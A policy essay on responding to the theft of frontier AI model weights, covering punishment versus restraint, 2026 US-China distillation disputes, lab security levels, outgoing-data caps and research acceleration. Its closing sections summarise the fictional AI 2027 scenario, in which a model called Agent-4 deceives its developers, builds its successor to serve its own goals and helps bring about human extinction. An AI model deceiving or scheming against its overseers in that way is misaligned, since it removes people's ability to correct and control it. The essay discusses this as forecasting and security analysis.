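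Studies of cyber conflict suggest that victims may overestimate the danger of escalation. In *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined cyber disputes between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that most were minor and that states generally held back. This makes punishment look less risky, but the disputes may have stayed small because the victims showed restraint. If so, the record doesn't show what happens when victims retaliate. None of the disputes concerned anything like a frontier model.

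### The objection that restraint invites repetition

The calculation so far includes only one further theft. But a leader that keeps building models keeps giving the thief new targets, and a thief that goes unpunished learns that it can steal the next model too. Other states may draw the same lesson. On this view, a victim should sometimes punish a theft even when doing so leaves it worse off in that instance, because a reputation for punishing theft can deter later attempts.

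The example can include this by treating each new model as a round. A victim that never punishes has a 0.60 chance of theft each round, so it loses 0.60 × 100 = 60 on average. Always punishing lowers that chance to 0.45, but the victim then loses 125 per theft, because it loses another 30 by punishing and regains only 5 by damaging the thief's use of the model. Its average loss is 0.45 × 125 = 56.25 a round, which is 3.75 less than if it never punished. To start this policy, the victim has to punish the theft that has just happened, at a net loss of 25.

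Whether the savings exceed that loss depends on how much later rounds matter. If each round matters w times as much as the one before, the savings total 3.75 / (1 − w).

| Weight of each round relative to the one before | Total saving from always punishing | Net cost of starting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 37.5 | 25 |

The objection holds when w is above 0.85. If the victim also hardens its security and halves the chance that a theft succeeds, the saving drops to 1.875 a round and w has to exceed 0.925. If one penalty deterred the thief permanently, the victim would save 15 a round without punishing again, and w would only have to exceed 0.40. Supporters of punishment and supporters of restraint could agree on every number in the original example and still disagree about whether one penalty would have that effect.

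In AI development, w would be low if the competition seemed likely to end within a generation or two of models, but it could exceed 1 for a while if each model were worth more than the last.

Evidence from 2026 gives the objection some support. Early in the year, Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns. By September, the figure was nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Copying apparently grew while Washington was still discussing penalties. However, the two counts don't cover the same companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns. Distillation is also much cheaper and safer than breaking in to steal weights, so copiers probably repeat it more readily.

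One reply is that a victim can prevent repetition by making theft fail, which political scientists call denial, as opposed to punishment. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that threats of retaliation do little against cyber operations short of armed conflict, and that states should concentrate on anticipating and blocking them. There is some evidence that this can work. The Business Times reports that, according to a person familiar with Z.AI, better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. But an unnamed source is weak evidence, and a company behind schedule may like to blame its rivals. Moreover, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers can buy logs of legitimate customers'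 conversations with American models, which is very hard to stop.

A victim can also warn the thief privately. This avoids forcing either government to defend its honour in public, and the victim can choose how much evidence to reveal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned something similar in November over alleged Chinese espionage at Nvidia. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he intended to raise the matter in his own meetings, while Trump was not expected to mention it to Xi. A private warning does not deter other thieves who never hear of it, and the thief will start ignoring warnings after several bring no consequences.

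The remaining reply is to keep the penalty in reserve and threaten to impose it after the next theft. A threat that works does the victim almost no harm. However, in the example the victim will again face a gain of 20 against a loss of 30 after the next theft, and the thief knows this. The threat is credible only if the victim changes this calculation in advance. It could pass a law that makes the sanctions automatic, for instance, or reduce its dependence on the thief's exports, such as by finding another supplier of rare earths, so that retaliation hurts less. If the victim makes no such preparations while it holds back, its restraint is just a concession.

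### Whether the thief is greedy or afraid

These replies all leave open how a particular thief would react to punishment. Robert Jervis described two possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor that sees restraint as weakness and tries to gain more. In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack, so a penalty meant to deter provokes another hostile move. Jervis thought that neither model fitted every conflict and that much depended on the rival's intentions.

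A state may steal a model because it wants to overtake the leader, or because it fears what the leader will do with a permanent lead. If the motive is fear, punishment could raise the chance of another theft. If that chance rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the victim would lose 10 instead of gaining the 15 it had hoped for. Damaging the thief's use of the model would offset only 5 of that loss, so the victim would be worse off even before counting the other drawbacks of punishment.

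American and Chinese behaviour in 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which model applies. China's draft rules on trade secrets look like a step in a spiral, but the rare-earth restrictions look more like successful deterrence of the United States by China.

The objection to restraint is therefore strongest when the thief acts from ambition rather than fear and better security can't keep up with its attempts. The victim must also expect many more rounds, know who the thief is, and have a penalty it would lift if the thefts stopped. These conditions could easily hold for a small state or a company that depends on American customers. For the Chinese government in 2026, the evidence on most of them is mixed, and a penalty that China could answer with rare-earth controls would be expensive.

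### Washington and the distillation campaigns of 2026

The American response to distillation is a partial precedent for leaving a theft unpunished. The US government believed that Chinese companies were copying American models, and it had ways to punish them, but it also had many other issues to discuss with Beijing.

The Trump administration had already shown restraint on other security matters. In February, *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026) reported that the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. Officials had designed these measures partly to stop Beijing from using its access to American data to steal intellectual property. Two of Alper's unnamed sources said that after a trade truce in October 2025, managers told the staff who police foreign technology threats to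 focus on Iran and Russia. The Commerce Department replied that it was actively using its powers against such risks.

In April Kratsios, the White House adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. His memo said the administration would share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The administration also held a threat in reserve, saying it would "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable", as quoted in The Telegraph India's *White House accuses China of large-scale theft of US AI intellectual property ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Trump was due in Beijing the following month.

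The threat came closest to action in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Bessent and Kratsios both described distillation as stealing, and the administration was reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Transformer wrote that blacklisting might scare off enough American customers to change Moonshot's behaviour, but doubted how much difference that would make, since nobody outside the company knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. It favoured tighter chip controls, which would slow Chinese developers whatever their methods.

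On July 24 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Its stated reason was the security of government data, not distillation, so the order should not be counted as a penalty. The notice became public only on October 19, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

China responded to the accusations by promising "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext for containing Chinese AI. The three agencies' September warning came with advice to developers on detecting distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that efforts to sanction the companies responsible had not yet led to any official action. At the Washington summit later that month, Trump said he and Xi were content to leave AI "exactly where it is". Some Americans had wanted him to press Xi about distillation.

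The summit produced bargains that punishment might have endangered. The two governments extended their trade truce to January 10 and agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The truce mattered because of rare earths, but the extension was for only two months and Chinese exports of the metals remained far below their earlier level, so Washington was protecting a bargain that hadn't delivered much. Washington did keep most of its existing chip controls. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had excluded controls that were national security issues from the trade talks.

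Washington became tougher after the summit. The October sanctions over Google's secrets were the first under a federal law on intellectual property theft to target Chinese entities. The rule on remote computing came in November, just before Trump flew to another meeting with Xi. Neither measure punished distillation itself. Bessent had pushed for action on chips for months, but according to the Los Angeles Times, it had been slowed by Trump's courtship of Xi and by advisers sceptical of economic warfare.

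Trump's explanation for the delay resembles the formula's cost of punishing. Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026) reports that he was asked why the Commerce Department hadn't acted earlier against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said that doing so could have caused "a blow-up with China". He didn't say there whether waiting would lead to more diversion, which is the other half of the comparison. The main change by November was in public opinion. GZERO Media saw the rule as an attempt to calm the outcry over espionage at Nvidia without antagonising Beijing too much. A government may therefore begin or end its restraint for reasons that have little to do with the risk of another theft.

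Enforcement will be another test. Under Commerce Department guidance issued on December 1, some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission to continue. The department promised to consider their requests case by case. The trade truce will expire five weeks before that deadline unless the two governments extend it again.

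## Hardening security after a theft

Hardening security after a theft protects only the next model and the research behind it, because it can't bring the stolen model back. It doesn't require the leader to accuse anyone, so it is easy to combine with restraint.

If the leader rebuilds its lead without hardening its security, the follower can steal its models again. Suppose the leader doubles its pace of research after the theft, which in Gan's model takes four times as much computing power. In the earlier worked example, it would regain its old capability gap of 0.0585 in about three months. But if the follower steals the leader's newest model every six months, the gap averages only 0.057 over two years. A leader that keeps its old pace and loses no more models averages 0.064 over the same period, and its gap is still growing at the end. But the faster leader does better in the first year,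 and a worried leader may not look much further ahead than that. These figures come from applying Gan's equation with constant speeds and aren't Gan's own results.

### The laboratories' security in late 2026

How much a victim could quickly improve its security depends on how secure it already is, which outsiders can only estimate. In February 2024, Ladish (2024), who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights at the end of 2024, mainly because he assumed about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at level 3, and forecast that the leading American company would reach that level by December 2026.

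Sources from 2026 give little reason to think anyone had gone much further. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the default path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has automated AI research. That would be too late for a main purpose of SL5, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says a primary reason for having it is that a laboratory is approaching fully automated research. The standard also finds that commercial AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs.

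Much of the guidance was still in draft. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists talks on an SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data-centre security. In August NIST released a first public draft of its own analysis, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

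A reasonable guess is that the best-protected laboratories were at about SL3 in late 2026, but this rests on old estimates and one forecast, and no public audit confirms it. The protection of research methods is even harder to judge. RAND's report on algorithmic insights says only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures it recommends at the lower levels.

### A limit on outgoing data

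The quickest substantial improvement uses the size of the file. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the text that a model produces takes up very little space. A data centre can therefore cap the total amount of data that leaves it each month, at a level that leaves room for text but makes copying the weights very slow. The arithmetic is simple:

months needed = file size / permitted outgoing data per month

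Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, give an example in their notes. After a theft, their fictional American company closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. A thief using the same approach as before would then need over three months to extract the company's next model, a file of about 10 terabytes. This implies a permitted transfer rate below about 3.3 terabytes a month.

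That works out at roughly 1.3 megabytes a second. At six bytes a word, that still allows some 550 billion words of English text a month, so it's plausible that researchers working with text would barely notice the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the penalty to progress relatively low, but they made that judgement for a scenario, and nobody has tested it at a laboratory.

The limit has to fall if models get smaller. Dean, whose forecast supports the same scenario, counts weights as secure against a class of attacker if those attackers couldn't steal them in under two months. The next table shows the limit for two delays, based on his projected file sizes.

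| Date in the forecast | File size | Limit for a two-month delay | Limit for a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month | 3.3 TB a month |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month | 2.7 TB a month |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 1.7 TB a month |

If the company left its limit at 3.3 terabytes a month, the December model could leave in a month and a half.

A delay is useful only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. RAND found that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, which is discouraging. At a forecasting session in January 2025, ten participants estimated a 47% chance that the American government would discover a theft of frontier weights within a month. Dean adjusted that estimate upwards for his scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the limit alone wouldn't guarantee protection against a top-priority state operation,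 and they add elaborate inspections and an intelligence service on high alert.

The limit is also a problem for a company that trains one model across several sites, because those sites have to exchange weights quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that closing every fast connection would be the simplest robust solution, but would make large transfers impractical. The company in their scenario initially keeps the links between its training sites, but monitors them more closely and adds another layer of encryption.

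Protecting research methods requires different measures from protecting weights. Dean compares a kilobyte a month of the most important secrets with two terabytes a month of weights. He calls this a factor of a million, but it is two billion. No limit on outgoing data could stop a leak that small, so the main defence is to let fewer people know the methods. In Dean's scenario, the number of employees with access to the most valuable recent insights falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December. The company can restrict access this much because AI is doing much of the research. The same restriction would do far more harm to a laboratory that still depended on its staff's ideas.

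Other measures fall between quick and slow. In 2024 RAND thought that a laboratory could carry out most of the urgent measures RAND recommended within about a year if it gave them priority. A year is a long time after a theft, so a company that had put these measures off would start at a disadvantage.

### The time and cost of SL5

Protection against the most capable states takes much longer, partly because it requires different buildings and chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a network with no external connections that contains smaller "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and physically restricts outgoing data, and staff must test and sign all code before running it there. Anyone entering the most sensitive areas unescorted needs the highest level of vetting, and staff there work under a two-person rule.

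The standard warns that companies can't add these capabilities at short notice. Hardware security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to talk to chip makers while they are still designing the chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise says that building security into data centres from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

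Estimates of the time and money needed vary widely. Ladish, citing RAND, said the necessary research and development might take five years, and guessed SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a two-to-three-year government effort, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but only about data centers that run finished models.

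| Source | Time | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Up to five years | About a third of an AI company's budget |
| Dean, April 2025 | About 12 months from level 3 to level 5, for weights | A top-priority government effort, with help from superhuman AI |
| IFP | Two to three years to develop the option | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, March 2026 | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate | Work on the slowest parts has to start now |
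| RAND, August 2026 | Possible to build now | Running trained models only, with fixed software and limited connections |

Dean's 12-month timeline looks optimistic. At a security workshop in November 2024, 27 participants considered whether a government that made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion, could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 within six months. Six thought so and 15 disagreed. Seventeen of the 27 also thought that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without government help and a legal requirement or strong legal incentive. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may have been more worried than most.

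RAND's result could help a government protect a model it already depends on. It is much less useful to a laboratory trying to regain its lead, because researchers constantly change their software and a facility with fixed software would suit them badly.

Even Dean's estimate is longer than the 8.1 months that the leader in the worked example needs to reopen its old gap. A leader that started on SL5 only after the theft would therefore be exposed to another theft throughout its recovery, protected only by the quick measures. This is the practical argument for preparing early. The task force behind the standard wants laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, and IFP argues that developing this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

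Using the option would probably slow it, but nobody has measured by how much. The standard's most specific warning is that training across several sites may be infeasible, or may need very different methods, if the sites can exchange large files only by moving encrypted storage devices between them. The standard mentions synchronising sites once a day this way, but calls the idea speculative. A company with all its chips on one campus would lose much less.

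### What slower diffusion buys

Hardening can also slow the ordinary flow of knowledge to the follower. In Gan's equation, this means a smaller diffusion rate, δ. Halving it from 10.6% to 5.3% of the gap each month changes the worked example to

gap after t months = 0.202 × (1 − e^(−0.0532t))

If diffusion is halved, the old gap reopens after about 6.4 months instead of 8.1. Ending diffusion completely would shorten this to 5.5 months, so halving it provides nearly two thirds of the benefit. Halving diffusion is still ambitious, since security does little about published papers. The SL5 standard could reduce diffusion through other channels, because it also covers research code and model outputs and restricts some employees after they leave.

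The leader loses little by waiting a few months to slow diffusion, because diffusion is weak while the gap is small. If the leader starts slowing it three months after the theft, the old gap reopens after 6.7 months, only about a week later than with an immediate start. But a second theft in those three months would undo everything the leader had regained. The limit on outgoing data should therefore come before the tighter rules on publications and departing staff.

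Security that slows the leader's own research can easily cancel this benefit.

| Slowdown in the leader's research | Time until the old gap reopens, with diffusion halved |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 months |
| 10% | 7.5 months |
| 15% | 8.1 months |
| 20% | 8.9 months |
| 30% | 11.0 months |

A slowdown of 15% puts the leader back where it started. If a company gave up a third of its research computing to reach SL5, in line with Ladish's guess about budgets, Gan's assumptions imply a slowdown of about 18%, so by this measure alone SL5 wouldn't be worth having.

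The comparison changes when better security prevents another theft. Over two years, a leader that lost half its research speed but no more models would have a slightly larger average lead than one that kept its speed but lost a model every six months. But at half speed, the first leader would never regain all of its old lead. Security that slows research is therefore much easier to justify as a way to prevent thefts than as a way to slow diffusion.

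Gan's own result on slower diffusion, Proposition 5, concerns the catch-up time instead of recovery from a theft. With constant speeds, a capability gap G and the follower's own research speed a, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The proposition gives the effect of a small cut in either of the follower's two sources of progress, its own research and diffusion. Cutting research by 1% lengthens the catch-up time by about 1% of the calendar lag. Cutting diffusion by 1% lengthens it by about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lag is six months, the two cuts are equally effective, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

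The better choice therefore depends on the lag. If the lag is four months and the catch-up time is still 12 months, a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months, and the same cut in the follower's research adds 0.4. If the lag is eight months, the diffusion cut adds 0.4 months and the research cut adds about 0.8. Gan treats security for research methods as a cut in diffusion, and hardware restrictions such as chip controls as a cut in the follower's own research.

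Gan also computes larger changes without holding the speeds constant.

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Follower's own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

The ranking is of little use for choosing a policy, because Gan doesn't model the policies' costs. All of the results also assume that the leader is ahead. Immediately after a complete theft, the gap G is zero, so the catch-up time is zero at any diffusion rate. Hardening starts to lengthen that time only as the gap reopens.

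### Whether strong security encourages racing

Some people who work on AI risk worry that better security could make a race worse. If a rival can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is brief and losing isn't a disaster. Strong security makes the lead last, so both sides have more reason to rush. The opposing view is that a developer with weak security can't put safety first, because a thief could take its model and overtake it while it was being careful.

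Better security could encourage racing by making first place more valuable. The benefit of a sprint is the increase in the chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose, with invented values, that the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing if the weights stay secure, but that a theft would change this to 60 and 40. First place is then worth 100 more than second with perfect security and 20 more if theft is certain. If a sprint raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, its benefit is 20 in the secure case and 4 in the insecure one. If its downsides, including the safety work it displaces, total 10, only the first of these benefits exceeds them. The sprint would become worthwhile once the chance of a successful theft fell below 62.5%, so even moderate security could encourage it.

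Gan's figures suggest that the opposing view is right about the lost lead but exaggerates the danger of being overtaken. At equal capability, the follower does its own research at only 13% of the leader's full pace, so a leader that lost its newest model could slow down a great deal without falling behind, although it would no longer be ahead. The figure is about 35% for a follower with an eighth of the leader's computing power, and if the follower had equal computing power, the leader couldn't slow down at all without falling behind. The leader may not know which of these rivals it faces, and a cautious government would probably assume a strong one.

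Slower diffusion gives a leader that is still ahead more time for safety work. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for up to 15.2 months without losing its lead, instead of 12. If the leader spends the whole pause on safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. These probabilities depend on a deliberately pessimistic assumption that the leader's development at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the leader pauses, so it is no evidence against the view that a leader with secure weights would develop at full speed.

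Another reply is that laboratories will get strong security eventually. A government that has just lost an important model is likely to step in and secure the laboratory, and if it does, the choice is between having strong security before the theft or only after it. In the table for the invented example, a leader that is well ahead gains 5 percentage points from sprinting instead of 20, because it will probably win anyway.

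| Security | Position of the rivals | Benefit of a sprint to the leader | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong before any theft | Leader well ahead | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 10 |
| Strong only after a theft | Level | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 10 |
| Weak throughout | Level | 0.20 × 20 = 4 | 10 |

With these numbers, the leader sprints only if it hardens its security after the theft, because the theft has removed its lead and hardening makes the next lead worth racing for. The worry about racing is therefore strongest for a leader in this position. It still has good reason to harden, since otherwise it will keep losing models, but it should expect more pressure to race once it does.

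This reply assumes that the leader was far enough ahead before the theft to feel safe, which is doubtful if it sees a six-month lag as a narrow escape. It also assumes that strong security is achievable. Sceptics think that a determined state will always get into a company with thousands of employees and constant internet traffic, and the workshop participants' doubts about SL5 partly support this view. But if the sceptics are right, hardening also can't make a lead secure enough to encourage much racing.

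Strong security may also hide each side's progress. A government has less reason to hurry if its spies can see that its rival is no further ahead. Without that information, it may assume that the rival is ahead. In principle, a leader could keep its weights secure and still let the rival test what its model can do, but the rival would have to decide whether the model it was testing was the leader's best.

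## Accelerating the next model generation

A leader whose best model has just been stolen can try to build the next one sooner. It still has its chips, staff and customers, so it can start at once. Some ways of accelerating development take effect within days, but others take more than a year, and the leader may have regained its lead by then.

### Moving chips from customers to research

A frontier developer uses the same pool of chips to serve customers, develop new models and do safety research. Moving chips from customers to research is probably the quickest way to speed up the next model substantially, because the company needs no new equipment and nobody's permission. It can free chips within days by tightening usage limits or postponing a product launch.

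In Gan's model, a developer at full speed gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the other 45% to customers. Suppose that after the theft the leader raises the research share to 70% and leaves safety research alone. Customers are left with 25%, so they lose 44% of the computing power they had. Research gets 40% more, but its pace rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader's speed is multiplied by

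√(0.70 / 0.50) = 1.18

With this 18% increase, the leader in the worked example reopens the old capability gap in about 6.1 months instead of 8.1. Halving diffusion instead takes 6.4 months, and doing both takes about 5.1. These figures again come from Gan's equation with constant speeds. If computing power grows and better models speed up research, the shift to 70% shortens the wait from 5.3 months to about 4.4.

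Moving more chips helps less and less.

| Research share | Customers' share | Time until the old gap reopens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 8.1 months |
| 60% | 35% | 6.9 months |
| 70% | 25% | 6.1 months |
| 80% | 15% | 5.5 months |
| 95% | 0% | 4.9 months |

The first 10 percentage points save about as much time as the last 25. Even a company that turned away every customer would need almost five months.

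The main cost of this step is lost sales, which would have helped pay for the next data centre. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart, some executives want to keep scarce chips for research. Others reply that the company can't keep expanding without the revenue and investment that come from being first to market. The second group wins, and the companies release their models. A company with close domestic competitors may well make the same choice after a theft, since its customers could switch to one of them in an afternoon.

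### Automated researchers and earlier internal use

The leader can also have AI do more of the research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how this might go at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It measures the benefit with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

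Adding AI researchers speeds up research less than proportionally. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 in March 2027. They are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast, but they make research on algorithms only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need chips and extra programming brings diminishing returns. By June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies, which use 6% of its computing power, while experiments use 25%. Research on algorithms is then 10 times as fast as it would be without AI. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the supply of chips grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is about five times as fast.

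If these forecasts are roughly right, a leader can add automated researchers within days using few chips, but it will soon run short of computing power for their experiments. The thief can use its copy in the same way, so the leader can pull ahead only with more chips or a newer model.

A leader can give its researchers a newer model by letting them use each one sooner. Companies usually test a model before staff rely on it, and shortening that wait takes effect immediately and uses no chips. The gain can be roughly estimated from Gan's assumptions about how much research speeds up as models improve. If researchers had been using month-old models, switching to the newest would make them about 3% faster at the start of Gan's capability scale and about 20% faster in month 15. At the start, this would shorten the 8.1 months to about 7.7. The drawback is that the model would get less testing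 before it has access to the company's own code and computers.

The company can also keep the new model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. OpenBrain says the model is too dangerous to release, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Keeping a model private makes it harder for rivals to copy through distillation and frees the chips that customers would have used, though it doesn't protect the weights from a spy inside the company.

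### State money, state powers and mergers

A government can pay for more chips and electricity, but new data centres usually take more than a year to build. In the worked example, the leader regains its old lead before then without any help, so state money spent on construction mainly affects how far ahead the leader gets later. Against a stronger rival, the new data centres could still be ready in time to help, because the leader would take longer to regain its lead.

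Pooling existing chips is faster. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The government would take data centres from the companies that are behind and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

According to notes in *AI 2027*, this might work because the heads of the other companies cooperate. They don't sue, they accept nominal payments for their chips, and they and many of their staff join the merged project. American companies hold about 70% of the world's AI computing power, but 20 percentage points of that are scattered among small sites, needed for critical services, or too hard to secure.

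Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the leader's computing power by 2.5, which in Gan's model makes research 58% faster. If the merger took effect on the day of the theft, the old gap would reopen in about four months. The next table shows how delaying the merger changes this estimate.

| Step | When it takes effect | Time until the old gap reopens |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.1 months |
| Research share raised to 70% | Immediately | 6.1 months |
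| Computing power multiplied by 2.5 | Immediately | 4.0 months |
| Computing power multiplied by 2.5 | After three months | 5.3 months |
| Computing power multiplied by 2.5 | After six months | 6.9 months |

If a merger takes longer than about four and a half months, the leader therefore regains its old lead later than it would by simply shifting chips away from customers. The merged leader pulls further ahead after that, though.

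In *AI 2027* the companies agree and hand over their computing power within about a month. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, two companies discuss pooling their resources over the summer and merge in October, with the smaller one's shareholders receiving 40% of the new company. Both timetables look optimistic, because a real merger could face lawsuits and a competition review, and engineers would have to make the two companies' software work together. A merger would also give more people access to the weights just after a theft, when the leader should be trying to reduce that number.

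A merger removes some of the pressure from domestic competitors. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals Agent-2 and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to guard all three American companies. The companies accept the guards and carry on at full speed, mainly because each expects to lose to the other two if it slows down.

### What acceleration depends on

All these results assume that the leader has far more computing power than the thief. At its old pace, the leader would never regain its former lead over a thief with more than about a quarter of its research computing. Raising the share of the leader's computing spent on research to 70% raises this limit to about 46% of what the leader used for research before the theft.

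Acceleration also saves more time against a stronger rival. If the follower has an eighth of the leader's computing power, the shift to 70% cuts the wait from 14.2 months to 8.8, saving more than five months, compared with two in the original example.

For this to work well, the thief must also fail to steal the next model. If it steals the leader's newest model every six months, the shift to 70% raises the average gap only from 0.026 to 0.032, a small gain for taking away 44% of the customers' computing power.

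The rival may also speed up in response. If the follower in the worked example also moves 40% more computing power into research, the leader needs only slightly longer, 6.3 months instead of 6.1. This follower does so little of its own research that, to cancel the leader's gain, it would have to work 2.4 times as fast, using nearly six times the computing power. A follower with an eighth of the leader's computing power would only have to make its research 1.5 times as fast, using about 2.3 times the computing power. A state that pooled its companies' chips might come close to that increase. In *AI 2027*, the share of China's AI computing power working for the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, rises from almost half in mid-2026 to almost all by August 2027.

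Acceleration is therefore fairly safe against a weak rival, but the leader would outpace that rival anyway. The leader needs acceleration more against a strong rival, which can also undo the gains more easily.

### The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a theft and the race after it in more detail than any of the formal models, but it is a scenario, not evidence of what would happen. Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for such events, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

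In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 now, at the risk of losing their chance.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The company shows the model to the government in February, and the President adds security requirements to its defence contract. The changes come too late to stop Chinese hackers, who use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. An Agent-1 system that monitors network traffic flags the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

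The White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, whose first priority is to prevent another theft. The President also authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage to its isolated data centre and gain the United States very little. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

OpenBrain finishes Agent-3 the next month. It was already going as fast as it could before the theft, and the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 come from thousands of copies of Agent-2 that were already at work, so Agent-3 is not a response to the theft. The theft does strengthen the feeling of an arms race. A real company that was already racing might also be unable to go much faster after a theft.

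Security continues to improve through the spring. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some employees who worry about AI safety. One spy still gets through and keeps sending research secrets to Beijing until August, when the government taps employees' phones.

By then DeepCent has improved its copy of Agent-2 but is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. It is two months behind, so OpenBrain has not regained its six-month lead in calendar time, even though OpenBrain's research is much faster than before.

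In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more. Executives reply that DeepCent is just two months behind and that a pause could hand the lead to China. In October, they repeat the argument to a new committee of company and government representatives.

The executives treat DeepCent's two-month lag as the time it would need to catch up, and nobody in the scenario points out the difference. If DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, it needs about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. Better models of its own or more stolen secrets would shorten that, but OpenBrain could probably stop for longer than two months before DeepCent caught up.

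### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings. In the first, it votes to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, which don't work. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

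In October the executives had said the lead was too short to allow a pause. A month later the lead had grown, and they treated that as a reason to continue. If a short lead and a growing one are both reasons to race, regaining the lead will never make it safe to slow down. A government planning its response to a theft could decide in advance how large a lead would be enough to slow down.

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, establishes that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company, and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, DeepCent's model has become about as capable as OpenBrain's.

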